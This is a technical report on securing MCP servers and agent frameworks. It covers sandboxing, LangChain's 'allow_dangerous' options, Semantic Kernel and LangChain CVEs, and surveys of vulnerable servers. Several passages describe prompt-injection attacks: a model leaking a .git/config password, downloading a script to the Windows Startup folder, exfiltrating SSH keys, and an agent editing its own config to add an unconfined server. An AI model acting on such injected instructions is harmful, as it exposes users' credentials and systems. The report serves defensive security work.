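The specification suggests passing directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead. Server configuration is safer than tool parameters, which the model chooses and a prompt injection can therefore change, as happened with `repo_path` in the reference git server. The user or operator writes the configuration, so a server can check that requested paths stay inside a directory specified there.

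### Confining the manuals server

The operating system can enforce a limit that the server's code can't ignore. One way is to run the server in a container, which gives a process its own view of the file system and network. The SDK needs no new feature for this, because the launch command can be the container program:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "manuals": {"command": "docker",
    "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i",
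             "--network", "none", "--read-only",
             "--cap-drop", "ALL", "--user", "1000:1000",
             "--mount",
             "type=bind,src=/srv/docs/manuals,dst=/srv/docs/manuals,readonly",
             "manuals-server"]}}}
```

Docker starts the server from a prepared image called `manuals-server`, which contains Python, the SDK and git. The `-i` option keeps standard input open so that the client can send messages. The server has no network connection, runs as an ordinary user, and can read the manuals but not change them. The rest of the user's disk is not accessible from inside the container.

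The table compares the two ways of running the server, assuming the author has added no checks. The last row uses the version of `manual_history` that passes a line of text to a shell.

| What the model sends | Ordinary subprocess | Container |
|---|---|---|
| `../../secret.txt` | The tool returns the file | No such file |
| `pumps/../prices.txt`, where `pumps` links to `/opt/supplier/pumps` | The tool returns the supplier's prices | No such file |
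| `.git/config` | The tool returns the file | The tool returns the file |
| A git option that writes to a file | git can overwrite any file the user can change | git can't change the user's files |
| A command that uploads the user's SSH key | The key leaves the machine | The command finds neither the key nor a network |

The container also removes the timing problem with symbolic links. An attacker who swaps a file for a link to `/etc/passwd` gets the container's own copy of that file, not the one on the user's machine.

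A container doesn't stop the server from reading `.git/config`, because the server needs the directory that contains the file and the container can't distinguish harmful requests for it from useful ones. Data can also leave the container without a network connection, because the tool's result goes back to the model. If `.git/config` contains a password, `read_manual` puts the password into the conversation, and the model can then follow an injected instruction to send it through another server that has network access.

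### What the NSA and the MCP project recommend

The NSA advises treating any tool call through MCP as potentially high-risk. For Windows, it suggests AppContainers, which run a program under a separate identity with few rights. For Linux, it suggests seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel, and AppArmor and SELinux, which restrict the files and other resources a program can use. It also recommends explicitly blocking any files or internal networks that a server doesn't need.

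The agency wants developers to isolate each tool, which is stricter than isolating each server. Both functions in the manuals server run in the same process, so a rule that lets `manual_history` start git also lets `read_manual` start programs. The developer would have to split them into two servers, or at least start git under its own restrictions. A split would be useful because the server that only reads files could run without permission to start any program.

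The NSA recommends routing connections to outside services through a filtering proxy, a program that allows only listed addresses and types of request. This suits a server that must contact one online service and would fail without network access.

The Model Context Protocol guide recommends that client developers start each server with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network, then let the user grant more, such as access to one directory. It suggests containers, application sandboxes or `chroot`, which changes the directory that a process treats as the top of the file system. `chroot` is the weakest of these because it doesn't restrict network access, and a process with administrator rights can escape from it.

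The guide also advises developers to keep the sandboxing software up to date. On Linux, a container shares the kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software can let a process escape the container.

### What confinement costs

The NSA's list contains one mechanism for Windows, three for Linux and none for macOS. A host that runs on all three systems needs separate code for each, or a container program the user has to install. Docker normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine on macOS and Windows, so these containers don't work for a server that controls a Mac or Windows application.

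Someone also has to find out what each server needs. If the git repository for the manuals starts at `/srv/docs` instead of `/srv/docs/manuals`, `manual_history` fails in the container above because git can't find the version history. Mounting the larger directory fixes this but exposes the drafts next to the manuals. Legitimate links can break too. The container blocks `pumps/../prices.txt`, but it also makes every manual in the linked `pumps` directory unavailable until the operator mounts that directory.

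Many common launch commands conflict with a network ban. `npx` may have to download a package before the server can start, and it needs somewhere to write the files. The operator can install the package in an image beforehand and run the server without network access, but then has to rebuild the image for each update.

Confinement is least useful for tools that need wide access for their normal work. A coding agent's server may have to run compilers and tests, install packages and edit any file in a project. An attacker who controls the server can do the same within that project.

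Some of the most valuable data is stored off the machine. The NSA describes a GitHub server that received blanket permission to act for the user across public and private repositories, so malicious or compromised tools could copy private content into a public repository. A container would not have prevented this, because the server used only the network connection and access token it was supposed to have. Limiting the token to particular repositories and operations would have helped.

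### Who should switch it on

The SDK starts each local server, so it could sandbox all of them. But it receives only a command and its arguments, which don't show that the manuals server needs `/srv/docs/manuals` and no network. A sandbox with too few permissions would keep servers from starting, as happened when hosts left out a few environment variables, while one with enough permissions to avoid such failures would protect very little.

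An SDK could instead add settings for permitted directories and network access, and translate them into the right mechanism on each system. Server authors could state what access their servers need, and the host could show the request to the user before applying it. The user's approval would still matter, because a malicious server's author could ask for access to the whole home directory.

A desktop host is better placed to set the limits because it can often detect which project the user has open, and it can prompt the user before granting more access. It can also apply the same limits to every server, including one added by an attacker. The Docker entry above is weaker in this respect because its limits are in the same configuration file as the command. An agent that can edit the file, as in the Windsurf attack, can add a server without limits. It could also use Docker to give a new server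 access to the whole disk, since permission to run Docker often amounts to administrator access.

Operators of hosted services usually know which directories, accounts and outside services their servers use, and they typically run one operating system, so they can write and test a single set of rules. They can also run the service under an account that has no access to personal files. A desktop user could do much of this by hand, but would have to repeat it for each new server. Someone who pastes in a ready-made configuration also has little reason to know that the server can read everything they can.

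## Dangerous features that stay off until a developer enables them

Some features are inherently dangerous. For example, a tool that runs Python code written by a model has to accept code, and a sandbox only limits the damage that code can do. A library's maintainers can leave out such a feature or make it raise an error until the developer sets an option with a name like `allow_dangerous_code`. The agent framework LangChain has several of these options, and OX Security's proposed flag for stdio commands would work the same way.

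### How an unsafe option differs from a check

Once a developer sets an unsafe option, the library treats harmful and harmless values alike, because it checks only whether the option is set. `safe_join` instead checks every path it receives, so it can accept `pumps/p200.md` and refuse `../../secret.txt`.

The advantage is that the developer can use facts the library doesn't have. Suppose the author of the manuals server adds a search tool using LangChain and FAISS, a library that finds similar pieces of text. LangChain saves part of the search index as a pickle file, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Loading a pickle file runs its instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include calls that run system commands.

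```python
# Raises a ValueError
index = FAISS.load_local("/srv/docs/index", embeddings)

# Loads the index, whoever wrote it
index = FAISS.load_local("/srv/docs/index", embeddings,
                         allow_dangerous_deserialization=True)
```

Loading the file is safe if the server author's own script created it and nobody else can write to the folder. The server author may know this, but LangChain can't determine who wrote the file.

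### LangChain's three options

| Option | What it guards | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_dangerous_deserialization` | Loading pickle data, such as a saved search index | Loading raises a `ValueError` |
| `allow_dangerous_code` | Agents that analyse tables by running Python written by the model | Creating the agent raises a `ValueError` |
| `allow_dangerous_requests` | Tools that send web requests chosen by the model, and some chains that run its database queries | Creating the tool or chain raises a `ValueError` |

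LangChain's `allow_dangerous_deserialization` option defaults to `False`. Its reference page warns that altered data can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. The option was added around spring 2024.

The new default broke working programs. According to SemanticDiff's *Allow passing `allow_dangerous_deserialization` when loading LLM chain*, some model classes, such as the one for Databricks, now needed the option, but the function that loaded them as part of a saved chain couldn't pass it on until a LangChain contributor changed it. Every function between the developer and the risky call must also pass the option on, and someone writing one of those functions can avoid that work by setting the option to `True` for everyone who uses it.

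The error can also reach someone who can't judge the risk. A post on the user forum of Dataiku, a commercial data platform, shows the platform's own search server failing because it called `load_local` without the option. The error message distinguishes a file you created yourself from one from "some random site on the internet", and includes the setting that makes the error go away. The distinction is useful to the search server's developer, but a customer may not know where the file came from.

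An option protects only the functions that check it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1514* (2026) describes a flaw in `FAISS.deserialize_from_bytes`, which loads the same kind of data as `load_local`, but from memory instead of a folder. The flaw let an attacker run commands through a crafted pickle, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) gives its publication date as 17 September 2024. The maintainers had probably protected `load_local` and overlooked `deserialize_from_bytes`.

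### The 2025 flaw in LangChain's own format

LangChain also has its own format for saving objects, in which `dumps` converts an object to text and `loads` rebuilds it. A dictionary with the key `lc` marks a LangChain object. For example, this one stands for a secret that the loader should read from an environment variable:

```json
{"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}
```

`dumps` should have escaped any dictionary like this in ordinary user data, marking it as plain data. It didn't, so the loader replaced the dictionary with the actual key. This flaw, CVE-2025-68664, also let an attacker use the marker to create objects from LangChain's trusted packages with arguments of their choice, and some of those objects contact the network or use files as soon as they are created.

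LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), says the most common attack route was through fields of a model's response, which prompt injection can control. Some of LangChain's streaming functions saved and reloaded those fields internally, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer had never called `loads`.

NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) shows that the US vulnerability database received the report on 23 December 2025, and gives the fixed versions as 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The fix made `dumps` escape the marker and also changed what the loader does by default:

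| Behaviour | Old default | New default | How to relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which classes the loader can create | Any serializable class in LangChain's trusted packages | Only classes on a "core" allowlist | `allowed_objects="all"`, or a list of classes |
| Reading secrets from the environment | On | Off | `secrets_from_env=True` |
| Templates in the Jinja2 language, which can run code | Allowed | Blocked | `init_validator=None` |

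The escaping fixes the original vulnerability without developers having to decide anything. The new defaults limit the damage from untrusted text that an application passes straight to the loader, and from any similar bugs found later. OSV lists these defaults as breaking changes, though most applications that load only standard LangChain objects need no edits.

These three settings have less obvious names than `allow_dangerous_deserialization`, and searching the source for "dangerous" would find none of them. A reviewer can guess what `secrets_from_env=True` does, but could mistake `init_validator=None` for routine cleanup and miss that a template may now run code.

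The permissive settings soon led to a vulnerability in LangChain itself. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reported that some of LangChain's older code called the loader with `allowed_objects="all"`, a broader setting than it needed. An attacker could again make LangChain create trusted objects with harmful arguments. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) rates the severity at 8.2 out of 10, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44843* lists the fixed versions as 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. If a library's maintainers use a broad setting where a narrower one would do, its users probably will too.

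### The 2026 flaws in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its `SessionsPythonPlugin` runs model-written Python in a cloud sandbox, and helper functions copy files between the sandbox and the host, the machine where the agent runs. In the .NET version, the download function accepted any path and carried a `[KernelFunction]` label by accident. According to Microsoft (2026), this label made it available to the model as a tool, so the model could choose where on the host to save a file.

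An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a script inside the sandbox and then download it to the Windows Startup folder. Windows would run the script the next time the user signed in. In both the .NET and Python versions, an injected prompt could also make the upload function copy private files, such as SSH keys, from the host into the sandbox.

Microsoft's advisory for this flaw, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), appeared on 6 February 2026 and lists the fixed versions as 1.71.0 for .NET and 1.39.3 for Python. The developers removed the label that let the model call the download function, and Microsoft says this change alone stops the attack. For developers who call the function from their own code, the fix also added a check that the file path is inside a permitted directory.

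Microsoft says only that uploads received "similar opt-in protections". According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, an entry in a security vendor's database, the developer must set `EnableDangerousFileUploads` to true and list the directories that uploads may come from. If so, Microsoft's phrase is misleading, because the developer opts in to the uploads rather than to the protection. Miggo says the option also covers downloads, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*, an AI-generated summary, describes it as covering only uploads, which fits the option's name better.

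This fix is stronger than a simple on-off option. After a developer enables uploads from `/srv/docs/manuals`, the plugin still checks every path, so an injected request for an SSH key fails.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version's in-memory store for searchable data. Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When the model asked for hotels in Paris, the store inserted the city's name into a line of Python and ran that line to filter the results:

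```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

An attacker could use a quotation mark in a city name to end the text early and add code. The developers had blocked a list of dangerous names to prevent this, but Microsoft's researchers bypassed it by using names that weren't on the list. They also got around the removal of Python's built-in functions by starting from an ordinary `tuple()` and working through Python's type system to a function that runs commands.

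The repaired filter uses an allowlist of harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and blocks nearly everything else. Microsoft's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026), lists 1.39.4 as the fixed version and suggests that anyone who can't upgrade avoid the in-memory store in production. Microsoft's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), confirms that the flaw allowed remote code execution through the filter.

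The new filter is an automatic check that developers don't have to enable. That suits this feature because hotel searches don't need to run arbitrary Python. With an option called `allow_dangerous_filters`, every developer who wanted an ordinary search would have had to accept a risk that the maintainers could remove.

### What an option makes visible

Reviewers can find LangChain's main options in a project with one command:

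```
grep -rn "allow_dangerous" .
```

Automated scanners can detect when code enables a dangerous feature. In March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *faiss* (2026) flagged an instruction file for AI agents because its example loaded a FAISS index with `allow_dangerous_deserialization=True`. The scan didn't require information about where the index would come from, so it couldn't determine whether the example was unsafe in any particular program.

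Named features also help developers check whether they are affected when a flaw becomes public. After the Semantic Kernel advisory, the software company Kentico (2026) audited its product Xperience and found no use of `SessionsPythonPlugin`, so it could tell customers that they weren't affected. Before the disclosure, developers who used the in-memory store had no similar sign of the risk in their own code, because the line that ran the filter was inside Microsoft's library.

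Once a developer enables the option, the default no longer protects the server. The search index in the manuals server may be safe when the author writes the code, but another developer might later add a tool that saves files under `/srv/docs`, without changing the line a reviewer approved. A prompt injection could then make the agent replace the index with a malicious pickle, which the server would run the next time it starts.

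Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, hosts some models that come with their own Python code. Users of its library must set `trust_remote_code=True` to allow that code to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over a respected account and changes the code in a popular model. Users who had already set the option would run the new code if they downloaded the update.

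### How often developers set these options

Nobody appears to have counted how many projects set LangChain's options, or how many of those have a good reason to do so. The evidence on routine use is indirect.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. This suggests that most models work with the option off, as they should if it is meant for exceptional cases. But this is a share of repositories, and a few popular models can account for a large share of downloads. The researchers' example of a model loaded with the option is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. Anyone who loads a model that way has to set the option, whether or not they have read the code. The researchers also studied more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies.

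Examples can make an option look like an ordinary part of the call. An agent following the instruction file that Gen Agent Trust Hub flagged would set the option without assessing the index. This is only one file, but any tutorial that includes the option could have the same effect.

AI coding assistants may make it more common for developers to enable dangerous features, though studies so far measure insecure code in general. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write setup instructions for a web server and a database. Without security guidance, all 16 produced code with security weaknesses. With detailed security requirements in the prompt, four produced compliant code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found that GitHub Copilot was more likely to write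 secure code when the prompt specifically requested it. An assistant told only to fix a `ValueError` receives no request for secure code, and the error message supplies a one-line fix.

A name that states the danger plainly could still help the person who reviews the assistant's code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that engineers were about as confident in security-sensitive code from AI assistants as in routine code, and that no tool marked the difference. The word "dangerous" in a generated function gives anyone who reads the function at least some sign that the code is security-sensitive.

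### Which features suit this design

An unsafe option works best for a feature that few programs need and whose safety depends on facts outside the library. The safety of LangChain's pickle loading does depend on such facts, since a file the developer's own script wrote is acceptable to load, but an identical one from a stranger is not unless someone has inspected it. However, more programs need the feature than is ideal. Anyone who saves a FAISS index in LangChain's usual way has to set the option to load it again, so even careful developers get used to setting it. Storing the documents in a format that holds only data would remove the need for the option.

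Automatic checks are better when most programs need the feature and the library can recognise a harmful value, as with the hotel filter. File uploads only partly meet these conditions. Composio's *Changelog* (2026) describes a different approach from Semantic Kernel's. When a tool's author marks an input as a file to upload, Composio's SDK still uploads it automatically, but since April 2026 it has refused paths in common credential locations by default. Existing tools keep working, and a request for an SSH key in its usual folder fails. A confidential contract in an ordinary folder can still be uploaded, whereas Semantic Kernel's list of permitted directories would block it unless the developer had listed that folder.

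An `allow_dangerous_files` option would do little to protect the tools in the manuals server. Every useful call to `read_manual` opens a file, so the developer would have to enable the option for the tool to work, and the server would still need a containment check to reject paths such as `../../secret.txt`.

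## What surveys of deployed servers have found

The flaws in the reference git and filesystem servers show that server developers make these mistakes, but not how often. Since mid-2025, several teams have tried to count them, with headline results ranging from about one flaw in 380 repositories to a warning sign in half of all servers. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted, so the rates are weaker evidence about SDK defaults than their size suggests.

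### How the surveys worked

Most teams scanned source code without running it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six catalogues of MCP servers in June and July 2025. They ran Semgrep, a code scanner, with its standard rules and checked whether each finding was in an MCP tool's code. They identified 833 vulnerable servers, about 1.2% of the entries.

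*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official MCP collection and the rest from GitHub. SonarQube, a general-purpose scanner, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The most common was an exposed credential, such as a password or key, which appeared in 3.6% of servers. SDK checks on paths or arguments can't remove a key from source code, so they couldn't affect a large part of the 7.2%.

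The largest study of the official MCP registry is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which took a snapshot of all 21,643 servers in August 2026 and obtained code for 14,353. A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness and found at least one high-severity match in 11.1% of the servers. Kraishan then checked 294 matches by hand and used the share that were real to lower the estimate to about 7.6%.

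Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, searched for something much broader. They listed sensitive functions, such as those that open files, run system commands or make network requests, and looked for them in 8,060 servers. At least one appeared in 4,095 servers, or 50.8%. (The paper's introduction gives 11.2%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

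Two surveys confirmed flaws by running servers. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched 39,884 repositories for code that passes a tool argument to a dangerous function without an adequate check. They then ran the suspect servers and tried to exploit them through a language model connected to the servers' tools. They confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared.

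Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers already running on the internet. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers. Padilla ran a full set of tests on 414 of them and, after checking the most likely findings by hand, reported 68 vulnerabilities.

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 67,057 catalogue entries | Servers with a scanner finding in a tool | 833, or 1.2% |
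| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | Servers with a general scanner finding | 7.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 servers | Servers that call a sensitive function | 4,095, or 50.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Flaws confirmed by an attack | 106, or 0.27 per 100 repositories |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaws checked by hand | 68, or 16 per 100 servers |
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers | Servers with a high-severity match | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |

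The table leaves out OX Security's extrapolated figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

### What counts as a server

The 1.2% from Li and Gao is too low as a rate for the servers they scanned. They collected entries from six catalogues but scanned code from only four, and their tool could extract MCP tools from 31,058 entries. The 833 flagged servers are 2.7% of those entries. Li and Gao also checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms. If the same proportion applied to all 833, about 750 would be correctly flagged, or 2.4% of the entries, but all 41 came from one catalogue, mcp.so.

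Catalogues also contain many unusable entries. Guo and colleagues discarded 52% of the 16,950 server entries they collected because these were placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code. They also found that roughly a third of projects appeared in more than one catalogue. A survey that counts entries can therefore count the same server several times and include entries that have no code and so cannot be vulnerable.

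One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the share of vulnerable servers may be lower than the 16% that Padilla's count of 68 suggests. The sample leaves out every stdio server, which Padilla acknowledges may be the majority of all MCP servers. It also leaves out 226 of the 640 confirmed servers, some because they had gone offline and others because they rejected the test requests. Servers that rejected the requests are probably better protected than those that answered, so leaving them out raises the measured rate.

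Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. A high figure was almost guaranteed because Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without authentication. A server without OAuth may also still restrict access with a fixed key. In the only scan that recorded whether servers required any credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without one.

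### What counts as a flaw

A call to a sensitive function may be safe. A search for `subprocess.run` would flag all three versions of `manual_history`, including the one with `safe_join` and the `--` marker. Guo and colleagues say that such matches don't imply exploitation. Their 50.8% is better understood as the share of servers in which a mistake could have serious consequences.

The surveys also differ in how they treat intentionally powerful tools. Sun and colleagues don't count tools designed to run arbitrary commands, because those tools are working as intended. Padilla emphasizes the 687 such tools on the confirmed servers, all available without a credential. Both choices are reasonable, because an SDK's input checks could not make such a tool safe, but requiring authentication would at least limit who can use it.

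Scanners make many mistakes. Sun and colleagues tried two existing MCP scanners on 130 servers that experts had judged free of the relevant flaws and 130 with known ones:

| Scanner | Clean servers wrongly flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 | 83 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 of 130 | 95 of 130 |

False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers are vulnerable. At the error rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 2,440 others. A survey that published the raw result would report about 25% of servers as vulnerable instead of 1%.

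In Kraishan's manual checks, the scanner's accuracy also depended on the kind of flaw. The scanner was right in 39 of 42 cases involving dependencies without a fixed version, which it can recognise from a single line. For command injection, which requires following a value through the program to see whether it reaches a shell, it was right in only 7 of 42 cases. Kraishan concludes that surveys that don't measure their scanner's accuracy can't be compared with each other.

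Surveys disagree on the prevalence of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. Hasan and colleagues used a scanner made for MCP and reported it in 5.5% of servers. Kraishan used pattern matching and found no cases in 14,353 servers. The difference in samples is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Confirming each flaw with an attack avoids most false alarms but misses some real flaws. Sun and colleagues could not test servers that depend on outside services unavailable during the scan. The attacks also worked only if the model passed on the harmful value unchanged, and it often "corrected" an odd-looking path or escaped the quotation marks in the value. A more patient attacker may still be able to exploit flaws that these attempts failed to trigger, so the count of 106 confirmed flaws is a minimum.

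The tool missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%, but this understates its miss rate because the tool itself had originally found 67 of the 130. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

### Command injection

Estimates for command injection fall sharply as the definition gets stricter. Guo and colleagues found functions that run system commands in about 1,410 servers, or 17.5%. Kraishan scanned for signs that servers used such functions unsafely and found them in 152 servers, or 1.06%. The corrected estimate is 0.18%, or about 25 servers, with a plausible range of 0.09% to 0.32% because only 42 matches were checked, all by one person.

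Padilla's tests raised automated command injection alerts on 38 of 414 live servers, or 9.2%. Padilla hasn't measured how many such alerts are correct. The category also includes attacks on database queries, and the one confirmed case Padilla describes in detail was of that kind. The figure is therefore not good evidence that command injection is 50 times as common on live servers as in Kraishan's registry sample.

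None of these surveys gives a separate figure for argument injection, the flaw in the reference server's `git_diff`. Sun and colleagues recommend passing arguments as a list, which prevents command injection but not argument injection. A process helper that rejected leading hyphens might therefore prevent flaws that the published rates don't include.

### Path traversal

The evidence on path traversal is thinner. Kraishan's eight categories don't include it. Padilla reports alerts for manipulated resource addresses on 24 of 414 servers, or 5.8%. Of the surveys, this comes closest to testing what version 2 of the Python SDK checks by default, but the test was loose. It sent path traversal strings as resource addresses and as page markers in long lists, and flagged a possible flaw if the reply's length differed from normal. A server that correctly refused the request with an error message could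 therefore be flagged too.

Sun and colleagues individually describe seven of the 106 flaws they confirmed. Three are path traversal, three are command injection, and one lets an attacker choose an address for the server to contact. These are selected examples, so the proportions may not hold for the full set. All seven were in tools because the team tested only tools, which the Python SDK's default path checks don't cover.

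One of the three shows how hard it would be to extend those checks. The lanhu-mcp server accepts a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses that number unchecked in a file path. The SDK would receive an argument that looks like a web address and would have no way to detect that part of it would become a path. Using `safe_join` where the author built the path would have caught the problem.

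### Figures from security vendors

Security companies report much higher rates. CloudTweaks (2026) cites an Endor Labs survey of 2,614 MCP implementations that found that 82% use file operations "prone to path traversal" and 34% use functions related to command injection. These figures measure the same sort of thing as Guo and colleagues' count. Almost any server that reads files could be among the 82%, whether or not it checks the path.

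Kennedy (2026), writing for Endor Labs, which sells security software, argues more broadly that MCP servers inherit old flaws such as path traversal and need the same security practices as other applications. The confirmed cases support this argument even without the percentages.

Securin says that 1,219 servers, nearly half of those it scanned, have path traversal vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the 106 flaws of all kinds that Sun and colleagues confirmed in almost 40,000 repositories, even allowing for the many they must have missed. Securin probably counted code that could be vulnerable rather than confirmed flaws.

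ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* reports that another security company, Backslash, found dozens of servers that allowed arbitrary commands. That count combines careless process calls, missing input checks and path traversal, so it is little help in judging how common each flaw is.

### What vulnerability records add

Public vulnerability records can show which flaws researchers report most often. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept the 24 that concerned MCP. Most of the 24 were of high or critical severity, and most involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Checks on paths and arguments are meant to prevent these flaws, so the records are a better argument for such checks than any of the prevalence rates.

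The records can't show how common the flaws are, because nobody knows how many servers researchers examined without finding anything. Even the number of relevant records is uncertain. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a search of the US vulnerability database, also in February 2026, that returned 116 entries. The paper classifies 35 of them as concerning open-source MCP servers, 11 more than the other team kept, even though that team also included clients and SDKs. Adding reports from GitHub brought the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

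### Why these surveys can't measure a default

None of these surveys compares similar servers built on SDKs with and without a particular default. Some come close enough to be misleading.

The most common serious weakness was open network exposure, which affected 9.6% of servers, or 6.8% after correction. The scanner looked for lines of code that listen on every network interface, accept requests from any website or turn authentication off. Kraishan blames defaults, describing these settings as the easiest path in current templates and frameworks, and recommends safer defaults. That explanation is plausible, but the scanner could only find settings written in a server's own files, so it would miss an unsafe setting inherited from the SDK. The 6.8% therefore mostly measures settings that server authors wrote or copied, and leaves out the cases that a new SDK default would fix most directly.

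Guo and colleagues found that Python and TypeScript servers often use libraries that validate the structure of input. Go and Rust servers use fewer of these libraries, so their developers may have to write checks by hand. The team counted which libraries servers declared, but didn't compare how often the servers had flaws. Such libraries also do little by themselves to stop path traversal.

Kraishan found high-severity matches in 44.2% of servers that used an outdated connection method and 12.3% of those that used its replacement. The older group probably contains more neglected code, so this comparison is not enough to show that the new method made servers safer. Larger programs also had more matches, and popularity had only a weak protective effect.

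### A study that would settle the question

Version 2 of the Python SDK would allow a fair test, because it added path checks to resources but not to tools. Researchers could find servers that offer files through both and compare each server just before and just after it moved to version 2. The author and purpose would stay largely the same, and the tools would serve as a control group.

Researchers could find candidates as Li and Gao did, by checking whether each npm package depends on a known MCP SDK. The same method would work for Python, but they would have to install each server to see which SDK version it uses, because many projects declare only a range of versions. Kraishan's list of 8,900 servers with more than one published version would be a useful starting point.

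The researchers would run each server in a container, with a marker file just outside the permitted directory, and send the requests directly instead of through a model. They would count a flaw only if the contents of the marker file came back. This avoids both the scanners' false alarms and the model's habit of correcting strange values. Each server would face four tests:

| Request | What it would measure |
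|---|---|
| A resource address with `..`, both plain and encoded | Whether the default stops the attack in real servers |
| A tool argument with `..` | Improvements that have nothing to do with the default |
| A resource address that follows a symbolic link out of the directory | Whether authors still write their own containment checks |
| Ordinary addresses from the project's own tests | How often the default breaks a working server |

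The effect of the default would be the change for resources minus the change for tools. Suppose the share of servers that leak the marker file falls from 6% to 1% for resources and from 6% to 4% for tools. The share falls by five percentage points for resources, but it falls by two for tools without the default, so the default accounts for about three.

The symbolic link test matters because a default can make authors careless. An author who relies on the SDK's string checks and leaves out `safe_join` has a weaker server than one who wrote a proper check under version 1. If more servers failed this test after the upgrade, that would count against the default even if attacks with `..` no longer worked.

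Researchers could also run each version 2 server a second time with the resource checks turned off. Any difference between the runs would come from the SDK alone, because the author's code would be identical. A search of public code for settings such as `reject_path_traversal=False` would show how many authors have turned the checks off. The study should also count servers that stay on version 1, since a new default can't protect a server whose author upgrades late or never.

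The main obstacle is the number of servers needed. If the default cut the rate of leaking resources from 5% to 1%, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 280 servers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the comparison would need about 2,900 in each. Subtracting the change for tools would increase both numbers. None of the surveys reports how many servers offer files as resources, and there may not be enough such servers.

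A smaller experiment could use random assignment to remove the differences between careful and careless authors that make the surveys so hard to interpret. Researchers could ask developers to write a file server, give half of them an SDK with the default checks and the other half the same SDK without them, and then attack the servers. The experiment could also test a default that no official SDK has yet, such as a path type for tool arguments that requires the author to name a directory.

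## Enforcing checks in the library or leaving them to authors

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the choice between building a check into the SDK and leaving it to server authors rests on general arguments and the record of older software. A default check in the SDK would add little if nearly all authors wrote correct checks themselves, but it could protect thousands of servers if many authors leave the check out.

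### The case for building checks in

An SDK's maintainers can write a check once, test it thoroughly and deliver it to every server that upgrades. If the SDK lacks the check, each author has to know about the flaw, write a correct check and remember to call it in every tool. The path checks in the reference filesystem server and in Mastra's documentation server failed in different ways, so researchers had to find each mistake separately and each project had to fix its own.

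The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes this argument for software in general. Its *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries and expanded in October 2023, asks manufacturers to sell products that are secure without extra configuration. It places responsibility with manufacturers because security spending by a few manufacturers benefits all their customers. It also warns against fixing flaws one at a time, because after a manufacturer repairs one failure to sanitize input, attackers often find unrepaired routes through the same product.

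CISA is especially critical of hardening guides, which list the settings a customer should change to make a product safe. Customers may never find the guide, or may not know enough about attacks to follow it correctly. Some guides don't work even when customers follow them exactly, because their writers didn't understand attackers either. CISA would replace them with "loosening guides", which start from a safe product and explain the risk of relaxing each setting. By this standard, the C# SDK's warning about inherited environment variables is part of a hardening guide, while the Python SDK's page on exempting a resource from path checks is a loosening guide.

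This guidance doesn't transfer perfectly to SDKs, because a server author is both a customer of the SDK and a manufacturer to the people who use the server. Under CISA's reasoning, both the author and the SDK's maintainers therefore have duties. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, a July 2024 notice on command injection issued with the FBI, fits SDKs more closely. It tells manufacturers to provide "safe building blocks" for their own developers and to automatically reject risky calls such as `os.system` when a developer submits code.

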